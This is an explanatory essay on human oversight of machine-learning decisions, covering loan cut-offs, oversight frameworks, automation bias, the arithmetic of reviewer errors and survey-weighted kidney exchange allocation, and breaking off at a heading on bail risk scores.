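# Human judgement in ethical decisions made with machine learning: oversight and the cognitive tools that support it

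## Ethical decisions, machine learning and the people who check it

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program derives its rules from past examples, rather than a programmer writing them by hand. Banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies use it to score people on, for example, how likely a borrower is to default, a patient to get worse, or a defendant to miss a court date. Some organisations decide by the score alone. Others give it to an employee who makes the formal decision, and software used this way is called a decision support system.

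Many philosophers, researchers and lawmakers think ethical decisions made with machine learning need human judgement. Roughly, they want a person to decide each case by weighing reasons that no rule or score fully captures, and to answer for the result. Organisations usually try to provide this through human oversight, in which a person, the overseer, monitors the system and intervenes when it goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act legally requires such oversight for high-risk systems. But an overseer's review can also make decisions worse, and simple arithmetic is enough to work out when.

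### Ethical choices inside a loan score

Suppose a bank trains a system on its old loans. Its developers must first choose what to predict, and "will miss three payments within two years" is convenient because the bank's records contain it. The records don't show whether a loan left the borrower better off, so a borrower who repays by going without heating counts as a success. The records also cover only people to whom the bank lent, so the system learns nothing directly about the applicants whom earlier loan officers turned away.

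A bank using the finished score can refuse someone who would have repaid or lend to someone who will default. Developers can usually reduce one error by accepting more of the other, but they can rarely eliminate both. They make this trade when they set the cut-off, the level of predicted risk above which the bank refuses. Suppose a default costs the bank £5,000 and a repaid loan earns it £500. Lending to an applicant whose probability of default is p is then profitable on average when 500(1 − p) is greater than 5,000p, which puts the cut-off at one in eleven, or about 9%. If the bank counts not only its own money but also the loss to a reliable applicant it refuses, and values that loss at another £500, the cut-off rises to one in six, or about 17%. The bank would refuse an applicant with a 12% risk under the first cut-off and lend to the same applicant under the second, using the same data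 and model. Counting the harm that a default does to the borrower would lower the cut-off again. The data can't determine these weights, so somebody at the bank chooses them, quite possibly without thinking of it as an ethical decision.

A cut-off also treats everyone with the same score alike. An applicant who missed payments during a long hospital stay may get the same score as one who habitually misses them. A loan officer who calls the applicant, learns about the hospital stay and decides not to count the missed payments is using judgement in the sense above.

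### Building ethics in, or putting a person over the system

One response to all this is machine ethics, the project of building machines whose behaviour is ethically acceptable, in some versions by having them make moral decisions themselves. The philosopher James Moor called machines "implicit ethical agents" if their designers only constrain them to avoid bad outcomes, and "explicit ethical agents" if they work out what would be right. A loan system with a hard ceiling on interest rates is an implicit agent, while one that weighed an applicant's need against the bank's risk and decided what was fair would be an explicit one.

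Human oversight leaves the last word with a person, and it comes in two main designs. In a human-in-the-loop design no decision takes effect until a person approves or makes it: the loan officer signs every refusal. In a human-on-the-loop design the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in: loans go out within seconds, and a supervisor with a screen of running totals can suspend lending. (Weapons policy has a related demand, meaningful human control, under which a system must respond to relevant human reasons and its actions must be traceable to a person who understands it.)

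The signature in the first design guarantees less than it seems to. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own data protection authority, points out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process amounts to an automated one. Some authors call this "quasi-automation". The EDPS concludes that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is making the decisions and oversee it accordingly.

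Authors have used "oversight" to mean rather different things. In the summer of 2025, a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, brought together specialists in artificial intelligence, human-computer interaction, psychology, philosophy and law to try to establish a common understanding of the term (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, *Challenges of Human Oversight*). *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which presents the resulting framework, defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law indicates that they should.

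Under this definition, oversight must be "deliberate", so a colleague who happens to notice something odd does not count as an overseer. An organisation has to appoint overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. Oversight is effective only if it makes harms less likely and less severe, so even a conscientious overseer is ineffective if their interventions leave people no better protected.

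Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways of passing that test:

- Handover: a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence. The loan system cannot process a self-employed applicant's accounts, and an officer handles the file.
- Error detection: a person spots inadequate outputs among apparently normal ones and decides whether to override them. The officer notices that a confident refusal rests on another customer's debts.
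- Synergy: a person overrides the wrong outputs and leaves the right ones alone, up to the point where person and machine together do better than either would separately.

An officer who reviews files one at a time cannot do all of this. If applicants from one ethnic group are refused because of the score at twice the rate of another, each refusal may look defensible, and the pattern shows only in the totals. The framework therefore separates three types of oversight. In real-time oversight, people check individual outputs. In systemic oversight, developers watch performance over weeks and retrain or redesign the system. In compliance oversight, an officer enforces legal and contractual obligations. Someone checking individual outputs can report a suspected problem to people who have the data to test it.

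### What an overseer needs

A definition of oversight by its results sets out what an organisation should achieve, but not whom to appoint or what to give them. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the same goal of reducing risk and ask what a person needs to pursue it reliably. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

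Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. How much an overseer needs depends on the setting. The overseer of a factory robot may need a stop button, while the overseer of a tool that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking. Sterz and colleagues exclude what they call pseudo-options, such as a broken stop button or an office where nobody acts on the overseer's objections. The EDPS describes a similar case in Poland, where between 2014 and 2019 an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Client advisers had the authority to change a job seeker's category, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above.

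Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, which risks are present, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. This knowledge need not be complete, and it sometimes includes social or moral norms. Software that explains its outputs can help, but its explanations can also mislead. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short vignettes. The clinicians chose less accurately when the machine's recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily readable explanation.

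Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through, which takes attention as well as freedom. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. Sterz and colleagues' example of a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles suggests that the problem can lie in the job as well as the person. If a job is so uneventful that a normal person cannot help losing attention, the oversight has failed no matter who holds the post.

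An overseer has fitting intentions when they want to reduce the risk, with due regard for the other interests at stake. The EDPS uses Robodebt as an example of oversight without fitting intentions. This Australian scheme ran from 2016 to 2019 and matched tax records against welfare claims to issue debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. Describing this as a failure of intentions may blame the wrong people, because management set the targets.

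Causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also the conditions for moral responsibility on a familiar account, so Sterz and colleagues equate effective oversight with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this view, a loan officer who cannot change a refusal, or cannot tell a bad one from a good one, is not morally responsible for letting it through, even if the job description says otherwise. Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations nonetheless shift blame onto such people. *Don't blame me* (2026) offers some experimental support for the link between choice and felt responsibility. Participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal connection between themselves and its crash, than participants who had one. These results concern how people felt, not how well they would have performed.

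### What automation does to the person watching it

An overseer has to keep meeting the four conditions for months or years. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants and flight decks, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) doubted that automation lets people do this. Her argument begins with a designer who regards human operators as unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that includes the hardest ones. They must watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

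Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced plant operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who spends long enough watching becomes an inexperienced one. Yet operators have to take over when something is wrong, which requires more skill than usual. Knowledge fades in the same way, since people easily retrieve what they use often and learn what works through feedback. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

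Monitoring a computer is also difficult. Vigilance experiments going back to 1950 had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A more fundamental problem is that the organisation installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, then asked the operator to check its decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". If the computer weighs more factors than the operator, faster and more exactly, the operator cannot retrace its work in real time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable.

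Only some of this applies to ethical decisions made at a desk. The half-hour limit fits badly, since a loan officer handles a series of separate files rather than watching a dial. The loss of skill fits well, because officers who only confirm scores get little practice in assessing borrowers. Gaube and colleagues list deskilling among the main open problems of AI oversight and point to a multicentre observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI assistance. The "impossible task" fits in part. An officer who tries to redo the statistical prediction will probably be less accurate than the machine, but looking for facts that the machine never received, like the stay in hospital, is a different task. The hope that people judge unusual cases better is most plausible there.

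Researchers have since named several ways reviewers go wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when available information contradicts it. The EDPS reports a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with classifications suggested by an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, regardless of their experience. Sterz and colleagues stress that the habit begins for a rational reason. When a system is nearly always right, it makes sense to direct attention elsewhere, and if nothing bad happens for a while, people gradually develop what the literature calls learned carelessness.

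Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people reject good outputs because they trust the machine too little or themselves too much. Boredom and status can also contribute to it. Sterz and colleagues mention overseers who deliberately overwrite outputs to feel needed, and Bainbridge knew of a plant where operators switched the process to manual on night shifts unless management was present.

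Anchoring is subtler than either because it does not depend on what people think of the machine. A number seen early pulls later estimates towards it. A judge who sees a high risk score before reading a defendant's file more readily notices facts that fit the score, and so tends to reach a high estimate even though the reading feels independent.

### The arithmetic of review

Sterz and colleagues require an overseer to have "sufficient" knowledge and deliberately leave the amount open. If we only count errors, we can be more specific about how good an overseer has to be.

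Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the detection of inaccurate and unfair outputs as a problem in signal detection, the branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from noise. Two rates describe such a person. Let c be the share of the machine's errors that the overseer catches and corrects, and f the share of its correct outputs that the overseer wrongly overturns. Let e be the machine's own error rate. Per case, review removes c·e errors and adds f·(1 − e) new ones. It therefore lowers the number of errors only if

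c·e > f·(1 − e).

If a machine makes 1,000 loan decisions and gets 2% of them wrong, it makes 20 errors. An overseer who catches half of those errors but wrongly overturns 3% of the correct decisions would fix 10 errors and introduce about 29, leaving about 39, nearly twice as many as the machine made alone. For review to reduce errors at that catch rate, the overseer would have to wrongly overturn less than about 1% of the correct decisions.

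The requirement tightens as the machine gets better, because there are fewer errors to find and more correct decisions to spoil:

| Machine's error rate (e) | Errors in 1,000 cases | Highest f at which review breaks even, if c = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 12.5% |
| 10% | 100 | 5.6% |
| 5% | 50 | 2.6% |
| 2% | 20 | 1.0% |
| 1% | 10 | 0.5% |

The lower rows of the table probably overstate how well the overseer does, because the table holds c at 50% throughout, and automation bias would be expected to lower c as the machine becomes more reliable. Bainbridge reached a similar conclusion by a different argument when she wrote that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

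An overseer who accepts everything has c = 0 and f = 0 and leaves the number of errors unchanged. This is rubber-stamping, or approval without an examination that could have changed the result. It wastes money and gives false comfort, but in the example above it produces fewer errors than the conscientious reviewer does. Telling that reviewer to be more suspicious would not obviously help, because general suspicion raises f along with c. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which language models acted as overseers, illustrates its terms with a 99% hit rate and a 58% false-alarm rate. Applied to the 1,000 loans, those rates would catch nearly every error but result in about 569 wrong decisions. Getting better at telling good outputs from bad ones does help, because it raises c without raising f.

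Another remedy is to send the overseer fewer cases. Suppose a filter picks out 100 of the 1,000 loans as doubtful, and these contain 15 of the 20 errors. With the same c and f, the overseer now catches seven or eight errors and spoils two or three correct decisions, so the total number of errors falls from 20 to about 15. Sterz and colleagues discuss one such technique, conformal prediction, in which the machine outputs a set of answers guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability. If the set holds one answer, the decision goes through automatically. If it holds several, a person chooses among them, and on certain tasks this has raised accuracy. The benefit depends on how well the filter picks out doubtful cases, and the EDPS cautions that automated systems are often poor at detecting the limits of their own competence.

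The calculation so far counts every error equally, but errors in ethical decisions are seldom equally bad. If a caught error is w times as bad as an error that the overseer introduces, review reduces total harm when w·c·e is greater than f·(1 − e). With the figures above, w must exceed about 2.9. A bank might well decide that wrongly refusing a family the loan that would keep them in their home is more than three times as bad as wrongly approving a modest loan. An organisation can also make the overseer's mistakes less harmful, for instance by having an override trigger a second review instead of a final decision. Choosing w is an ethical judgement, like choosing the cut-off, and it is a reason to demand stricter review where more is at stake. In its checklist, EDPS (2026) asks for more formalised and robust oversight where the risk to people is high, and accepts lighter arrangements where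 it is low.

Organisations often have only one number with which to judge their reviewers, the override rate, which is the share of the machine's recommendations that a reviewer rejects or changes. It counts useful and harmful overrides alike. Imagine two officers who review the same 1,000 loan recommendations, 20 of which are wrong, and who each override 20. One corrects 18 errors and spoils 2 good decisions, which leaves 4 errors. The other corrects 2 and spoils 18, which leaves 36. Both have an override rate of 2%. A rate close to zero is also ambiguous, because the reviewer may be approving everything unread or carefully checking a very accurate machine. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) found that policies agree in rejecting rubber-stamping but offer no standard for determining whether any particular form of oversight is meaningful.

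To measure c and f, an organisation must know which outputs were right. For loans it often cannot, because an applicant whom the bank refuses never gets the chance to repay. It can instead mix test files with known answers into the queue and count how many the overseer gets right. But it must use few of them. Bainbridge advised against using artificial failures to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the system, and an overseer who distrusts a good system will overturn more of its correct decisions.

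## Kidney allocation and the argument for human judgement

A transplant organisation could not assemble test files with known answers for its hardest choices, because people disagree about which patient should get a kidney. Far more patients need a kidney than there are donors. A transplant can give a patient decades of life, and those who don't get one may die waiting. Some researchers in machine ethics have proposed asking many people to choose between patients, fitting a model to their choices, and building the model into the allocation software. If this works, there is less reason to involve a person in each decision, since the system would already include people's moral views.

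### From choices to weights

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) took the idea from survey to software for kidney exchanges, which serve patients who have a willing living donor with an incompatible kidney. Two such patients can swap donors, and so can three or four in a ring. Finding the swaps that give the most transplants is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. Exchanges in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands therefore use algorithms to find them.

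Several sets of swaps often give the same number of transplants. Suppose Ada has blood type A and a donor of type B, while Ben and Carl both have type B and donors of type A. Ada can swap with Ben or with Carl, and the other man gets no kidney. Standard software chooses between the two men based on some detail of how it searches. Freedman and colleagues wanted to break such ties according to people's moral preferences.

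They began by asking 100 people, recruited through the online labour platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, which characteristics of patients an allocation policy morally ought to take into account and which it ought not to. Participants named age 80 times as something to consider, health-related behaviour such as drinking 53 times, and general health 44 times. Dependants came fourth with only 18 mentions, so the researchers kept the top three. (The instructions had used age as an example, which probably raised its count.)

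Each characteristic then got two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This gives eight possible patients and 28 pairs. Another 289 people each went through all 28 pairs and chose which patient should get the only available kidney, making 8,092 choices in total.

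To turn the choices into weights, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which treats every comparison as a contest between two players. Each patient i has a positive weight w_i, and the probability that a randomly selected participant chooses patient i over patient j is

P(i over j) = w_i / (w_i + w_j).

Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the observed choices most probable. In an illustration from the paper, 100 people compare each pair of three patients. They choose a over b 63 times, a over c 72 times and b over c 58 times. Weights of 1, 0.57 and 0.40 predict 64, 71 and 59. The predictions are slightly off because the model has to reproduce three percentages with two free numbers. (Only the ratios between weights matter, so the researchers can set one of them to 1.) In the real survey it had to reproduce 28 percentages with seven free numbers. These are the weights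 that Freedman and colleagues estimated:

| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health problems | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | rare | none | 1.000 |
| 30 | rare | skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | heavy | none | 0.103 |
| 70 | rare | none | 0.070 |
| 30 | heavy | skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | rare | skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | heavy | none | 0.011 |
| 70 | heavy | skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

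Suppose Ben is 30 and drank heavily, Carl is 70 and rarely drank, and neither has other health problems. Under the model, the probability that a participant would give the kidney to Ben is 0.103 / (0.103 + 0.070), or about 60%, compared with about 40% for Carl.

The adapted software works in two rounds. It first finds the largest number of transplants that the pool allows, counting every patient equally. It then chooses, from the solutions with that many transplants, the one whose recipients have the highest total weight. The weights therefore cannot reduce the number of transplants in that day's matching. Freedman and colleagues used the weights only to break ties because no participant had said whether, for example, two patients of one kind should come before three of another.

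Ada can swap with either Ben or Carl, and either swap results in two transplants. Ben has the higher weight, so he gets the kidney every time this tie comes up, even though 40% of people would have chosen Carl. Using the same data, the researchers could instead have held a lottery that gave Carl a 40% chance, and the survey doesn't determine which method is fairer.

The participants' choices also do not justify adding the weights together. Weights of 1 and 0.236 mean that about 81% of participants would choose the healthy 30-year-old over the one with cancer in remission. As Freedman and colleagues point out, this does not make saving the healthy patient four times as important. Yet the size of the gap can affect who gets a kidney. If there is a tie between saving the patients at the very top and very bottom of the table (total weight 1.003) and saving two patients from the second row (0.472),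 the software picks the top and bottom patients. The researchers also tried weights that keep the same order but fall in tiny equal steps from 1 to 0.993. With those, the totals are 1.993 and 1.998, and the software picks the two from the second row. In simulations, the alternative weights still gave almost the same results overall, so such conflicts must be rare or cancel out.

Each of the 20 simulations covered five years of daily matching. Both the standard and the adapted software matched about 62% of the patients who entered the pool. The standard software treated all eight kinds of patient alike, while the adapted software matched the highest-ranked kind nearly twice as often as the lowest-ranked. Although no participant had voted for this, nearly all of the difference fell on patients who were already hard to match because they had blood type O or a donor of type AB.

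Freedman and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and advise against using these weights in a real exchange. Workers on Mechanical Turk may not represent the public, and patients, donors and doctors would need a say. The survey also described a waiting list, where patients compete for a kidney without bringing a donor of their own. Some participants might have answered differently about an exchange, where Carl has a donor giving up a kidney on his behalf.

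### What the weights leave out

The weights summarise which patients people chose, but not how they chose them. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public to find out how people make these choices. Three of the researchers had worked on the kidney exchange study, so they were partly testing their own approach.

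Each participant imagined sitting on a hospital committee designing rules for kidney allocation. They discussed which characteristics should count, then made three choices, each between two patients, while explaining their reasoning. The patients could differ in six ways: years of life gained, dependants, obesity, weekly working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list, and past serious crimes. A script built the first comparison from two characteristics the participant had just called relevant, each favouring a different patient. Participants then rated how well five descriptions of decision strategies matched how they had decided, and discussed the use of AI in allocation.

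Models of moral choice commonly give each characteristic a fixed weight and add up the results. In such a model, a second dependant adds as much to a patient's score as the first, whatever else is true of the patient. Half of the participants used thresholds or similar rules that do not fit this pattern. One considered only whether a patient had any dependants, because they thought the suffering of children who lose a parent is enormous whether there is one child or two. Several ignored time on the waiting list until it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Two counted children only if the children, or the patient, were young.

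A more flexible model could account for all of this. The weights in the table above already do to some extent, because Freedman and colleagues estimated a separate weight for each of the eight patients instead of calculating it from age, drinking and health. But six characteristics with several values each produce thousands of possible patients, and no survey can cover them all without assuming some structure.

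People's reasons are hard to infer from their choices. Some participants counted heavy drinking against a patient because they thought the patient might not look after a new kidney. Others thought that a patient who had ignored warnings had a weaker claim to one. Both groups would choose the same patient in a survey, so a model would represent them identically. But they might well disagree about a patient who gave up drinking ten years ago, and the model's weights don't show how to decide that case.

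Four participants changed their minds about which factors mattered while explaining their reasoning. One had said that working hours should not count, but during a comparison decided that the hours seemed to indicate something about a patient's quality of life. Six lacked confidence in their decisions, and some wanted more information, which they thought might change their answer. Another participant chose a patient with a dependant and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

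Some of the responses Keswani and colleagues collected support modelling. Many participants picked "assign weights and add them up" as the strategy closest to their own, but they could only say which characteristics mattered more, not by how much. The Bradley–Terry model can supply these weights. The interviews show that people reason in these ways, but 20 participants are too few to establish how common each way is.

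### The same question ten times

Two of the comparisons in the interviews came from an earlier study of whether people give the same answer when asked again. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed participants 60 pairs of patients per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their characteristics shuffled. The researchers designed three of these six to be easy and three to be hard.

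The larger of their two experiments had 52 participants in the final analysis, after the researchers excluded 30 who had answered fewer than half of the questions. Participants gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time in the easy cases and 86% to 88% in the hard cases. Only five people were perfectly consistent across all six pairs.

Carelessness doesn't explain this well. The software asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer when they departed from their usual answer. In one of the hard pairs, they took 13.7 seconds on average when they did so, compared with 9.1 when they didn't. Participants wavered most when their own estimated weights gave the two patients similar scores, which suggests that they found these decisions close. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which puts kidney dilemmas to language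 models, cites several other studies in which people disagreed and hesitated even under controlled conditions.

The Bradley–Terry model can represent a close decision with two similar weights, which give a probability near 50%. But that probability can mean either that everyone is undecided or that half of the people firmly disagree with the other half. In one of the hard pairs, 53% of all answers favoured one patient and 47% the other, yet individuals gave their usual answer 86% of the time. People who were nearly undecided would have switched much more often, so most of the even split must come from steady disagreement between people. Weights fitted to everyone's choices at once, as in the kidney exchange study, would look the same in both situations. Overruling the firm views of 47% of people seems to need more justification than settling a doubt that everyone shares.

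Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all 5.76 million possible pairs. With one common type of model, the predictions from two sessions by the same person agreed about 80% of the time. When the researchers applied the same method to choices generated by a perfectly consistent rule, agreement reached only 89%, so roughly half of people's apparent instability comes from fitting a model to so few answers.

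Their measure of stability also doesn't distinguish a single change of mind from repeated switching. Someone who chooses one patient in the first five sessions and the other in the last five scores 50%, the same as someone who alternates. Yet the person who switched once may have thought of a better reason, like the interviewee who reconsidered working hours. In that case, the model should learn from the later answers, because averaging them with the earlier ones makes it worse.

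### Whether people decide better

Critics of machine ethics make two claims that are easily confused. The first is that people make better moral decisions than a machine could. The second is that a person ought to decide even if the machine would decide just as well. Evidence about the quality of decisions can support or undermine only the first claim.

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue that people can notice and respond to morally important features of a situation that no set of rules captures. Their main examples are military, but they intend the argument for any field that uses systems whose workings people cannot inspect. They draw on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to see what a situation calls for when principles are vague or conflict. They also argue that if this ability could be coded,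 engineers would probably have built it into the machines already. That is a weak reason, because engineers often manage things they could not do a few years earlier.

The interviews provide better evidence, though less than it may seem. Thresholds and conditional weights are still rules, so they count against simple models but not against codification itself. The stronger evidence is that participants asked for information the researchers had not provided. A person can ask for more facts, whereas software can weigh only those its designers thought to include. Kidney exchanges leave some room for this, since surgeons sometimes reject an organ after the algorithm proposes a match.

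However, ties between patients are a poor example of decisions that call for practical wisdom. Wood and Rebera accept that rules may be necessary in exceptional cases where even an experienced person cannot tell what to do, and the tie-breaking weights exist largely for such cases. Twelve of the 20 interviewees chose one patient in the last comparison, and eight did not. The interviewees were members of the public, whereas Wood and Rebera have in mind people with trained judgement and good character. But it isn't obvious that doctors would do better. Keswani and colleagues cite earlier research in which kidney specialists preferred to leave the social side of the question to policymakers.

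Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, argues that a machine which infers its moral principles from data isn't a moral agent, because it can never guarantee a decision in every case. The argument relies on Alan Turing's proof that no general procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will finish. But engineers can still prove that a particular program will finish, and the tie-breaking software searches a finite set of possible swaps. People can't guarantee a decision in every case either. One interviewee gave both patients the same number of points and then struggled to choose between them.

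Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum (2021), in *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, object to the idea that computation could be judgement. They call what computers do "reckoning", a term they take from Brian Cantwell Smith. Reckoning means processing data by set rules towards a set goal, and values can enter it only if people have settled them beforehand. Their account of judgement comes from the philosopher John Dewey. It involves imagining what each possible action would be like and working out, while deciding, which values matter. The interviewee who changed their mind about working hours fits this description well.

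On this view, developers who want to give a machine moral judgement must first turn it into reckoning, which removes what makes it judgement. Moser and colleagues apply this objection particularly to systems trained on surveyed preferences. They argue that such systems treat what people happen to prefer as what ought to be done, and reduce judgement to a popular vote. The rule that always favours Ben over Carl is open to this criticism, because nobody gave a reason for it beyond the numbers.

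Freedman and colleagues could reply that they used their own judgement about the vote. They decided to use the weights only to break ties, to leave out characteristics that more people rejected than accepted, and not to recommend the result for use. Exchanges already fix priorities in advance, through committees whose process Freedman and colleagues describe as often opaque and ad hoc. Staff who apply a committee's points are reckoning too. Any policy that treats similar patients alike has to settle some values before the patients arrive, because doctors who each decided those values anew would probably treat similar patients differently.

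Indurkhya (2019), in *Is morality the last frontier for machines?*, finds the same pattern in triage, the sorting of patients by who will benefit most from immediate care. Hospitals turned triage into step-by-step procedures so that staff with less training could do it quickly. People accept the results, but are more reluctant to do so when a machine runs a similar procedure. Indurkhya also sees a limit that supports Moser and colleagues. Until 1992, Australian courts held that the continent had been unoccupied before European settlers arrived. The High Court then rejected this because Aboriginal people had already been living there. An algorithm trained on the earlier judgments could not have reached that conclusion. A new survey on kidneys would likewise show a change in moral opinion only after people had changed their minds.

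Human moral decisions may also be flawed. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) write in *Computational ethics* that clinicians who ration intensive care in a pandemic may follow principles that they are not aware of, that differ from one clinician to the next, and that contradict each other. People also overlook relevant factors, and dislike of a group can sway them. A model fitted to past decisions could expose a factor that is not in any official policy. Ethicists and clinicians, with input from the public, would then have to decide whether it was a sound criterion or a prejudice.

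Awad and colleagues turn this into a general method based on reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts general principles and judgements about cases in light of each other until they fit together. Computational ethics does this with algorithms. In the paper's kidney example, researchers combine a written principle, such as maximising the number of transplants, with weights from people's choices. Suppose the resulting algorithm favours patients in good general health. When the researchers test it, they find that it disadvantages poorer patients, who tend to have more illnesses because they are poor. They realise that their considered judgements contained a principle nobody had stated, add it to the algorithm, and test again.

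The kidney exchange study could add another round of this kind. In the simulations, the weights mostly affected patients with hard-to-match blood types, and researchers could tell participants this and ask whether they still want to use the weights. This would partly answer the "popular vote" objection, because participants would be revising their views in response to reasons and consequences. It would not guarantee a good result, since a group's principles and judgements can be consistent with each other and still be prejudiced. Awad and colleagues warn that people who rely too much on moral AI may be less likely to develop their own moral reasoning.

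None of these studies compares human and model decisions against an independent standard, and it is hard to see what that standard would be. The evidence that people do better than software is strongest for noticing facts that the software lacks and for revising the criteria. It gives little reason to think that a person with the same facts as the software would choose better between Ben and Carl.

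### Deciding even if the machine is right

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that handing high-stakes decisions to AI can degrade human dignity even if human experts would have reached the same conclusions. She is concerned with people who already have duties to each other, such as doctors and patients or judges and defendants. Someone whose life depends on a decision is owed what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, giving proper weight to the fact that they are a person. Susienka thinks this requires a person to appreciate what is at stake in this particular life, make the decision and communicate it. She thinks people who hand such decisions over lose something too, because they give up part of their responsibility for one another. She concludes that there is a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public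 should deliberate about which.

The interviewee who expected to sleep badly was bearing the moral weight in roughly this sense. Another was most scared by the prospect of AI without empathy for the person's life. A more accurate model would not address either reaction. Following Susienka's argument also sacrifices little when breaking ties, because either choice gives the same number of transplants that day. But if people's choices led to more deaths than the software's, patients would have a strong reason to prefer the software.

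But it is unclear who should be responsible for the decision. The duties Susienka describes arise from the patient's relationship with their own doctor, who would be a poor judge between that patient and a stranger. Awad and colleagues note that most frameworks for rationing care in a crisis recommend leaving the decision to a clinician who is not treating any of the patients concerned. Fairness seems to require this separation, which conflicts with the closeness that recognition seems to require. Carl's doctor could explain another clinician's decision to him, but Susienka wants the person who communicates the decision to have made it and understood the stakes.

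The existing software is another problem for the argument, because it breaks ties by accident, without anyone considering Carl's life. If this is defensible as a kind of lottery that treats Ben and Carl equally, then some life-and-death outcomes are acceptable without anyone weighing them, and a defender of recognition has to explain why a lottery may decide them but a set of weights may not. If lotteries are unacceptable too, then by the same reasoning, so was what exchanges did long before anyone proposed learning from surveys.

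Wood and Rebera raise a different concern, answerability. They argue that people can take moral responsibility or be held responsible, and that machines cannot. A machine executes a process, so it makes no sense to blame it or demand that it justify itself. Susienka agrees that accountability matters but separates it from recognition, because worries about accountability usually concern mistakes, while even a correct decision can lack recognition.

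An interviewee in Keswani and colleagues' study liked the idea that "the computer can do the cold math on it", because they could then follow its answer without guilt. Indurkhya describes a similar relief among clinicians who follow an accepted triage procedure and no longer agonise over each patient. This relief benefits people who make such decisions every day, but it becomes a problem if Carl asks why he didn't get the kidney and everyone involved refers him to the computer.

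People can answer for a rule without making every decision under it. A committee that adopted the eight weights could tell Carl that it puts younger patients first in a tie like his, and defend that choice or admit that it was wrong. Freedman and colleagues think AI researchers share this responsibility and must understand what the weights lead to. A committee could explain and defend the decisions of a large neural network much less well, because nobody could tell Carl which characteristic had counted against him. So the need for someone to answer for decisions is a clearer argument for people controlling the rule, and being able to explain it, than for a person making each decision.

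Seventeen of the 20 interviewees wanted AI in kidney allocation to be used with caution and significant human oversight. Having a person sign off each match would help only if that person had the power and knowledge that Sterz and colleagues require of an overseer. A coordinator who approves the software's list every morning but sees only the weights lacks the facts to decide better and has no real part in the decision. An exchange could have that coordinator sign every match without anyone having compared Ben with Carl.

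## Risk scores in bail hearings and child welfare calls

The coordinator who approves kidney matches sees only the information the software has already used. Officials who set bail or screen calls about child abuse usually have information the software lacks, because they read a police officer's account or talk to a caller, and they may overrule the score. Researchers have been able to study such officials unusually closely in two counties. A county in Wisconsin withheld the score from a random half of its bail hearings, and a technical fault in a Pennsylvania county showed call screeners wrong scores.

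### What a bail score predicts

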